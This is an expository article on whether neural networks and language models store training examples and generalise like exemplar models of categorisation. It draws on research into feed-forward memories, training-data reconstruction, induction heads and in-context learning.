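A language model contains feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work like a memory. Leaving out the biases, such a layer computes

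output = ReLU(k₁ · x)v₁ + ReLU(k₂ · x)v₂ + …

Each k is the list of incoming weights of one hidden unit, and each v is the list of its outgoing weights. If the input x matches a unit's "key" k, the layer adds more of the unit's "value" v to its output, which affects the model's choice of next word. Irie and colleagues point out that these keys are different from the keys of the dual form, which are the training inputs themselves. A unit's key is a list of trained weights, and researchers have to find out which inputs it matches.

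Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each key, they collected the 25 openings of training sentences that matched it best, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as text about television programmes.

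These patterns are shared across openings partly because the method counted a pattern only if it appeared in at least three of the 25. A key tied to one sentence would have produced one strong match among unrelated openings, which the students couldn't have reported as a pattern. They assigned no pattern to 20–35% of the openings. The study also didn't compare the keys with random directions, in which annotators found as many patterns as in real units in BERT. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to the idea and reports the result stated in its title.

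Each layer also combines many memories at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units. In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring word in the layer's total output wasn't the top-scoring word for any single value. When there was a match, the word was often a very common one such as "the", or the input was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual units might store predictions for extremely common patterns. Such a unit would store a frequent phrase rather than one particular occurrence of it.

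### Facts with nothing in common

Some facts can only be learned one at a time. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. They traced the recall to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 units in total, but couldn't fully explain how those layers produce the answers.

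The fourth post in the *Fact Finding* series argues that this failure was to be expected. A circuit explanation needs meaningful intermediate steps, such as "wheel" on the way to "car". These steps are properties that many examples share and that help with the answer. Truly unrelated facts have no such properties, because if they did, anyone who knew the properties could use them to guess new facts. The intermediate steps can therefore only be arbitrary mixtures of individual cases.

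In an invented example of such a mixture, the network's answer is "basketball" if the outputs of two units add up to more than 2.5.

| Athlete | Sport | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | Basketball | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stephen Curry | Basketball | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aaron Judge | Baseball | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| George Brett | Baseball | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every total is on the correct side of 2.5. But unit 1 responds more to Brett than to Curry, and unit 2 gives the same output for James and Brett. We can describe either unit only by listing its outputs, and the information about each athlete is spread over both units.

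The team note that the same kind of list exists for any unit and any finite set of inputs. Such a list would also exactly describe an edge detector, but "responds to vertical edges on the left" is much shorter and also covers new pictures. An eye detector has a short description of this kind. A short description can also be combined with a list, as with English plurals, which mostly follow a rule, though a few, such as "children", have to be memorised.

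Pure lookup supports the exemplar view less than one might expect. When facts are unrelated, their similarity doesn't help predict one from another, so a network can store each fact separately without comparing inputs in the way exemplar theory describes.

Researchers still don't know how language models store facts, according to *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). The paper constructs feed-forward layers that store chosen facts, rather than analyzing a trained model. Such a layer shows only one way to store facts, just as the hand-written curve detector shows only one way to detect curves.

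### Recovering training pictures from the weights

Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) give striking evidence in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that weights can contain individual examples. They recovered dozens of training pictures, almost pixel for pixel, using only the trained weights of small classifiers.

The method relies on a theorem about ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. The network must have no connections that skip layers, and no biases except perhaps in the first layer. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes, then in the limit of very small steps the weights w settle, apart from their overall size, into the form

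w = λ₁y₁∇Φ(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(x₂) + …

Here ∇Φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output for picture x, as in Domingos's formula. Each y is +1 or −1 depending on the picture's class, and no λ is negative. Domingos's formula needs the gradients from throughout training, but this one uses only the gradients at the end, which anyone with the finished weights can calculate for any picture.

An attacker starts with random pictures and random λs, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the right-hand side matches the weights. If this works, some of the pictures turn into training pictures.

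Many training pictures drop out of the formula's sum. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) explains that only those closest to the boundary between the classes have a λ above zero, so a picture that the network classifies by a wide margin contributes nothing. The dual form, by contrast, keeps every entry.

The equation may also have more than one solution, just as several training histories gave the toy detector weights of (1, 1). *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines the sets of pictures that satisfy it. The real training set is one of them, but an attacker who knows nothing beforehand about what the pictures look like may be unable to tell which.

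The size of the training set is another limit. A set of 500 small colour photographs contains about 1.5 million numbers, and many networks have more weights than that, but CIFAR-10 has a hundred times as many photographs. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all attacks of this kind have needed simple networks and training sets of a few thousand pictures at most. *ImpMIA* uses the same equation for an easier task, picking out the training pictures from a pool of candidates.

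These reconstructions show that the weights of such a classifier contain distinguishable traces of training examples, which is half of the mechanistic claim. They don't show the other half, that the network uses those traces when it processes a new input. To recover the pictures, an attacker has to solve a large optimization problem that involves all the weights at once and takes many iterations. The classifier does nothing like this when it runs, and it never produces any of the pictures.

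### Memorising weights in newer models

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use curvature to separate memorisation from general computation, instead of looking for units. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a certain direction.

The loss on a memorised item is very sensitive to changes along a few directions that barely affect the loss on other items. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10 for a single item and 0 for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore tends to separate memorising directions, which have low averages, from general-purpose ones, which have high averages, without anyone having to label the memorised items first.

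This worked in both language models and image transformers. When Merullo and colleagues edited language models to remove the memorising directions, the models consistently got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. They could still do general logical reasoning and answer factual questions when the prompt contained the information. Recalling facts and doing arithmetic seem to rely on narrow, specialised directions even when the model hasn't memorised the particular question.

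So this kind of storage also occurs outside toy networks and deliberately mislabelled pictures. But each direction involves many weights, so the directions can't be read as a list of units that each hold one example. There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of the share of a current model's capacity used for memorisation.

How much an image generator copies exactly depends heavily on its training data. Developers now remove more duplicates, and Kowalczuk and colleagues say newer models memorise less as a result. In 2024 Hintersdorf and colleagues couldn't find any properly memorised captions in Stable Diffusion v2, but a year later Kowalczuk and colleagues found some in version 2.0, and the pictures for those captions also reappeared after pruning. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is still the only such model with a comprehensive public list of memorised captions, so comparable experiments on newer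 generators aren't yet possible.

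## Whether networks generalise as exemplar models do

Behavioural tests measure only a network's outputs, so they cannot show on their own whether it compares new inputs with stored examples. A network can store particular examples without using them to process new inputs, and it can produce the same outputs as an exemplar model without storing any. The results of these tests conflict for information that a network learned in training. The evidence is clearer for text in a language model's prompt, because transformers have a mechanism that compares the current input with earlier ones.

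### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta and colleagues based a score on their green circle puzzle. The score compares how a learner labels a green circle, as a "dax" or a "fep", after training on each of three training sets.

| Training set | Dax | Fep | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | Either |
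| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Either | Either |

The zero-shot set contains no circles. A rule-based learner classifies the green circle by colour, the only feature that separates the two labels. An exemplar-based learner gives the same answer because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. The partial-exposure set, the original puzzle, adds a purple circle, which affects only an exemplar-based learner.

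Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule shows the size of the effect. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1, the green circle in the zero-shot set has a similarity of 0.1 to the green diamond and 0.01 to the purple diamond, so the probability of "dax" is 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or 91%. Including the purple circle adds 0.1 to the total similarity for "fep", and the probability of "dax" falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.21, or 48%.

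The score is a network's accuracy after zero-shot training minus its accuracy after partial exposure. A purely rule-based learner scores zero. In the cue-conflict set, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, so if a network consistently classifies by one of them, that feature is easier for it to learn.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the score on learners whose methods they knew. They used four clusters of points on a plane and held one back for testing. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between the classes, scored zero. A Gaussian process, a kernel method that predicts from similarity to stored training points, scored high, and its score rose when similarity fell off faster with distance. Small ReLU networks scored in between. A network with 16 hidden units scored higher than one with two, but arranging a similar number of units in more layers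 made little difference.

The score measures whether a learner relies on more features than it needs, not whether it stores examples. In one of these checks, Dasgupta and colleagues gave logistic regression an extra input, the product of the two features, and its score became clearly positive, even though it keeps only a few weights and no training points. Conversely, Nosofsky's model with all its attention on colour would store every example and still score zero, because it couldn't tell a green circle from a green diamond.

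### Film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. After training only on reviews without the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly, although all of them contained "film". In the partial-exposure version, the training set included reviews with "film", but only those with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, and accuracy fell to 30.1%.

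That is well below the 50% expected from a learner with no preference between the labels. "Film" was evidently easier for the network to learn than sentiment, since the network got only 19.7% right in the cue-conflict condition. The large drop therefore reflects both the use of an unnecessary feature and how easy that particular feature was to learn.

A larger experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, helps separate them. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of attributes, such as sex and hair colour. Scores depended on how easy the attributes were to learn, but a line fitted through the results still predicted a positive score for equally easy attributes. Network size made no difference.

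Blond men are rare in CelebA, which makes them a natural test of generalisation. One small network recognised 75.1% of blond men as male when its training set contained no blond women, and 60.2% when the set included them. The added pictures were correctly labelled, and a network that did not use hair colour could have classified them without changing. When the task was instead to recognise blond hair, adding men with other hair colours to the training set lowered accuracy on blond men from 68.2% to 49.8%.

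A simpler explanation is that the networks pick up any correlation in their training data, such as the one between blond hair and being female. Dasgupta and colleagues tried training sets with the same correlation but a different mix of combinations, and the drop nearly disappeared. But the mix they used for faces included some examples of the combination being tested, which would help any learner, so the control doesn't settle whether the simpler explanation is right.

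These errors are evidence against the idea that the network finds the shortest rule and keeps to it. They are much weaker evidence against the circuits account, because a unit with weights on both hair and face shape would make the same mistakes without storing any faces.

### From the weights and from the prompt

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave transformers the same kind of test in two ways. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, with one feature in the first half and one in the second. The transformer received 12 labelled items and then had to label a thirteenth.

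The researchers tested what the transformers learned in their weights by keeping each item's label the same throughout training and making the 12 preceding items irrelevant. The transformers then labelled the held-out combination entirely by the one feature that mattered, as a rule-based learner would.

To test in-context information, they first trained transformers on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only the 12 preceding items could help. They then put the partial-exposure examples in those positions. This time the transformers chose the two competing labels about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. A third label was also available, so random guessing would have produced a different pattern.

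The match with exemplar theory may be only approximate. To balance the labels, the researchers showed one item twice as often as the others. A model that adds up an input's similarity to every presentation, as Nosofsky's does, should have favoured that item's label by nearly two to one. The transformers didn't, and the pattern was the same when the item wasn't repeated.

Chan and colleagues also tested language models, using words for colours and shapes and made-up labels. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, tended to classify by colour even when colour and shape were equally informative, so they used that tendency as the baseline. When only one feature predicted the labels, whether colour or shape, the model followed it more often than at baseline. Its in-context generalisation was therefore partly rule-based. This was less true of a model with 7 billion weights, and a model with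 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner.

Increasing the size of the transformers trained on number lists had no such effect. But these transformers began to use rules in context too when Chan and colleagues trained them on sequences that required a rule. The researchers suggest that natural language contains a lot of rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up.

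A somewhat newer model, OpenAI's o1-mini, also showed signs of using both similarity and rules. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) tested it with a game in which a player sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers belong to the set. With three examples, o1-mini relied clearly on rules such as "multiples of five", as people did. With only one example, people extended the set to nearby numbers and to numbers that fit a rule, whereas o1-mini stuck to the number it had been given.

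### Two results that seem to conflict

Dasgupta and colleagues found that networks rely on unnecessary features when they generalise from their weights, but Chan and colleagues found that transformers don't. Different ideas of what counts as a rule are unlikely to explain the conflicting results, because Ishita Dasgupta was a lead researcher on both projects.

One difference is that the two features in the number lists were designed to be equally easy to learn, while "film" was much easier than sentiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because small ReLU networks scored above zero on the clusters of points, where the two features were also equally easy. Other possible explanations are the architecture, the number of classes and the method of measurement. Chan and colleagues counted which label the transformer chose, without a zero-shot comparison. The two sets of experiments differ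 in all these respects, so they can't show which one matters, or that weights in general produce rules.

Later work on language models makes the contrast between weights and context even less clear. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave large models new information either through further training or in the prompt. Further training sometimes led to surprisingly narrow generalisation, and in some cases the models generalised better when the information was in the prompt. The study didn't test for rules and exemplars directly, but these results are the opposite of what one would expect if models learned broad rules in their weights and made narrow comparisons with examples in context.

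### Invented adjectives

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) compared a language model with Nosofsky's exemplar model on the English endings "-ity" and "-ness", which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), while those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

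The researchers chose GPT-J, an older language model, because its training text is public. They fitted the exemplar model and a rule-learning model to the adjectives and nouns in that text. They then invented 50 adjectives for each ending, checked that none occurred in the training text, and measured how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Best agreement, rule model | Best agreement, exemplar model |
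|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The regular endings don't help distinguish the two models, because both always predict the usual noun. Of the differences for the other two endings, only the one for "-ous" is statistically significant. The exemplar model did best when it counted every occurrence of a word, which gave common words more weight.

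The models predicted different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicted "pepulativity" because most similar adjectives take "-ity". But one of the closest real words is "manipulative", whose noun appears in the training text 1,544 times as "manipulativeness" and only 26 times as "manipulativity". The exemplar model that counted every occurrence predicted "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

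Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about common real nouns than rare ones, even for the most regular endings. A pure rule would build "selfishness" from "selfish" each time, regardless of how often the noun had appeared. They concluded that their results refute a rule-based account of this part of English and suggest similarity to stored exemplars instead.

The evidence against pure rules is stronger than the evidence for stored exemplars. Every occurrence of a word in training adjusts the weights, so a network can become more confident about common words without recording each occurrence separately. Ashby and Rosedahl's model shows that even a perfect match with Nosofsky's formula wouldn't prove that a network stores exemplars, and this match is far from perfect. The exemplar model reached about 70% agreement on the endings that matter, where guessing between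 the two possible answers would produce 50%.

Like GPT-J, GPT-4 depends on word counts. Models that counted every occurrence of a word matched its choices better than models that counted each word once, while the reverse was true for people. Perhaps as a result, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges on only 44% of the "-ive" adjectives and 40% of the "-ous" ones, which is worse than GPT-J.

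### How attention compares the current text with earlier text

An image network has no access to its training pictures when it runs, but a language model has access to the whole prompt when it predicts the next word. A transformer therefore compares the current word with earlier ones directly, through attention.

For every token (a word or part of a word), an attention head calculates three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query q with the key k of each token it can attend to, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

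weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(q · kᵢ) over all available tokens i)

The head's output is the average of the values with these weights. Training fixes how the head calculates queries, keys and values, and so determines what counts as a match. But the keys and values come from the prompt, and each token has its own, unlike the keys in a feed-forward layer or in the dual form.

So the mechanistic claim, that a network keeps separate traces of earlier inputs and uses them to process a new one, is true of attention. But these earlier inputs come from the current prompt, not from training.

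Induction heads are the best-known example. Suppose a story has mentioned "Ada Quill", and the name "Ada" now appears again. It takes two heads in different layers to predict "Quill":

- In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Quill" then carries the information that "Ada" came before it.
- In the later layer, the induction head looks for positions where the preceding token matches the current one. It finds "Quill" and copies it forward as the prediction.

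The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers disabled induction heads in small attention-only models and found that the heads contribute to in-context learning. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

### An exemplar formula inside a transformer

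The resemblance to exemplar theory can be exact. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied artificial sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of tokens just before it. They proved that a two-layer transformer can go through every earlier position, count how many of the preceding tokens match the current ones, and predict the next token m with this probability:

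P(m) = (sum of exp(β · matches) over earlier positions where m came next) ÷ (sum of exp(β · matches) over all earlier positions)

This is Nosofsky's formula in another form. If the transformer compares k tokens each time, the number of matches is k minus the number of mismatches. Every term then contains the factor exp(βk), which cancels, leaving exp(−β · mismatches). The number of mismatches is the distance, β takes the place of c, and the "category" is the token that came next. In the full version, each of the k places has its own β, much as each feature in Nosofsky's model receives its own share of attention.

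Suppose a text has contained "the red fox", "a red hen" and "one red hen", and now reaches "the red". The first phrase matches both words, while the others match only "red". With β = 2, and ignoring all other positions, "fox" gets a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and "hen" gets 2e² ≈ 14.8, so the probability of "fox" is 79%. With β = 0.5, it falls to 45%, making "hen" more likely. A high β makes the head rely on exact matches, while a low β lets it combine evidence from partial matches, which helps when exact matches are rare.

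D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in transformers they had trained, including some with a standard design. When every sequence began with a special start marker, the transformers could also add a small constant to every count by attending to that marker. Adding a constant is a traditional way to allow for words that haven't appeared yet.

Attention shows a similar gradation on ordinary prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that tokens after a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as those after a one-token match, and tokens after a three-token match drew even more. But the classic one-token pattern accounted for less than 2% of all attention, so attention evidently does a great deal besides this kind of look-up.

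### When the comparison develops and when it fades

A transformer has to learn to compare in this way, and may later stop doing so. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal version of the task and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

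In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed small transformers as they learned to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters, then a different drawing of one of them without its label. A transformer could copy the label from the matching character or, because the labels never changed during training, learn all 12,800 labels.

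The researchers tested which method a transformer was using by swapping the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, it followed the prompt and gave the swapped label. Later it gave the label it had learned in training. Even then it didn't rely on the weights alone, because it could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt, next to either character. Both methods were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

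During this switch, the second-layer heads hardly changed, but the first-layer heads stopped passing on information about the previous token and attended to their own position instead. The second-layer heads then picked out the label paired with the character in training, not the one beside the matching character. So a head that looks like an induction head may no longer be comparing anything with an earlier example.

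When the matching character in the prompt was exactly the same drawing as the unlabelled one, the transformer kept using the prompt, and so did larger transformers. Direct comparison seems to last when the match is easy, and to be replaced by learned labels when two examples of the same thing look different.

In language models, the change can be towards something more abstract. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The prompts contained ten examples of a task, such as pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input. Besides induction heads, the models had "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task as a whole.

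To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced a head's output with its average over many unshuffled prompts for the same task. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task. Such an average can't contain the examples in any one prompt, so it works more like a summary than a set of exemplars.

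Yin and Steinhardt then disabled each kind of head while sparing the most important heads of the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads harmed performance on these tasks about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads harmed it much more. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no heads changed in the other direction. They speculate that matching and copying helps models learn the more abstract method. This would fit Chan and colleagues' finding that larger language models are more rule-based in context, although neither team examined whether these heads cause it.

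Earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights.

The training data also affect how much a model depends on its prompt. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models of up to 14 billion weights to answer specialist questions, with eight documents before each question. In some runs, all eight came from the question's field, and in others none did. Models trained with relevant documents did better than the others when a test question came with documents that supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer. A model that can find information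 in its prompt needs to store less of it, and during training with relevant documents, the pressure to change moved from the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored knowledge, to the attention layers.

### What a network learns first

The order in which a network learns might also show how it generalises. If it builds categories out of stored examples, it should learn about individual items first and classes later. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in GPT-2 small, using copies saved throughout training.

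They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient, with verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", so the researchers measured how much the words the model predicted after that phrase differed between verbs of the same class and between verbs of different classes. Differences between these two classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences within them. For another pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference began to appear at the same time, and differences within a class did not come first in any case.

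Jian and Manning tested whether the training text alone would produce this order. They built a simple memoriser that counts the words occurring with each verb, and it learned individual differences first.

Houghton and Kapatsinski showed that this comparison depends on the choice of memoriser. Their simplest memoriser starts by assigning equal probability to every word after every verb, then moves its predictions for each verb smoothly towards that verb's true pattern. Across 5,400 runs, the classes separated first in 85%, individual differences appeared first in 12%, and the remaining 3% showed only one of the two changes or neither.

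The cause is how the differences are measured. The test for classes is relative, requiring verbs to be reliably closer to their own class than to the other, while the test for individual differences is absolute, requiring the average difference within a class to exceed 0.01. Suppose that early in training, verbs of different classes differ by 0.008 and verbs of the same class by 0.004. The classes already count as separate, but the individual differences are too small to register, even though both have been growing from the start.

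Light smoothing reverses the order because the learner then reacts strongly to the first few words it sees with each verb. Jian and Manning's memoriser used a smoothing value of 0.5. At that value, Houghton and Kapatsinski's more realistic memoriser produced each of the two orders in about 40% of runs, with ties in most of the rest. The simulated vocabulary was much smaller than GPT-2's, so the two settings aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that the comparison could easily have had a different outcome.

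None of this shows that GPT-2 lacks abstractions, and Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that transformers may learn them first. But if they are right that knowledge of a verb and knowledge of its class are inseparable in shared weights, better measurements of which is learned first won't settle the question either.

A different line of work reaches a similar conclusion about order. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that contain several pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule, followed by a new input. Training used only a limited set of rules, 16 in one experiment. There are two good ways to answer:

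- The general method fits a line to the pairs in the prompt, so it also works for rules that never came up in training.
- The memorising method scores each training rule by how well it fits the pairs, with weights that fall off exponentially as the fit gets worse, and averages the rules' predictions. It is an exemplar model whose stored examples are whole rules.

Turnbull and Simon used kernel machines, which learned the average of the training rules when given little data. With more data, they came close to the general method and did well on new rules. With still more, they moved towards the memorising method and got worse on new rules again. Kernel machines learn simple components first, and the general method is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one, so these machines approached it first.

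The researchers then trained transformers on the same number of rules but with simpler statistics, which substantially delayed memorisation. The theory therefore seems to apply to networks that learn their own features too. In Singh and colleagues' transformers, in-context learning faded as one circuit displaced another, but the theory offers an explanation for fading that doesn't require this. The most important finding for the debate about order is that a kernel machine learned the general pattern before the particular cases, even though it compares every input with stored examples by design.
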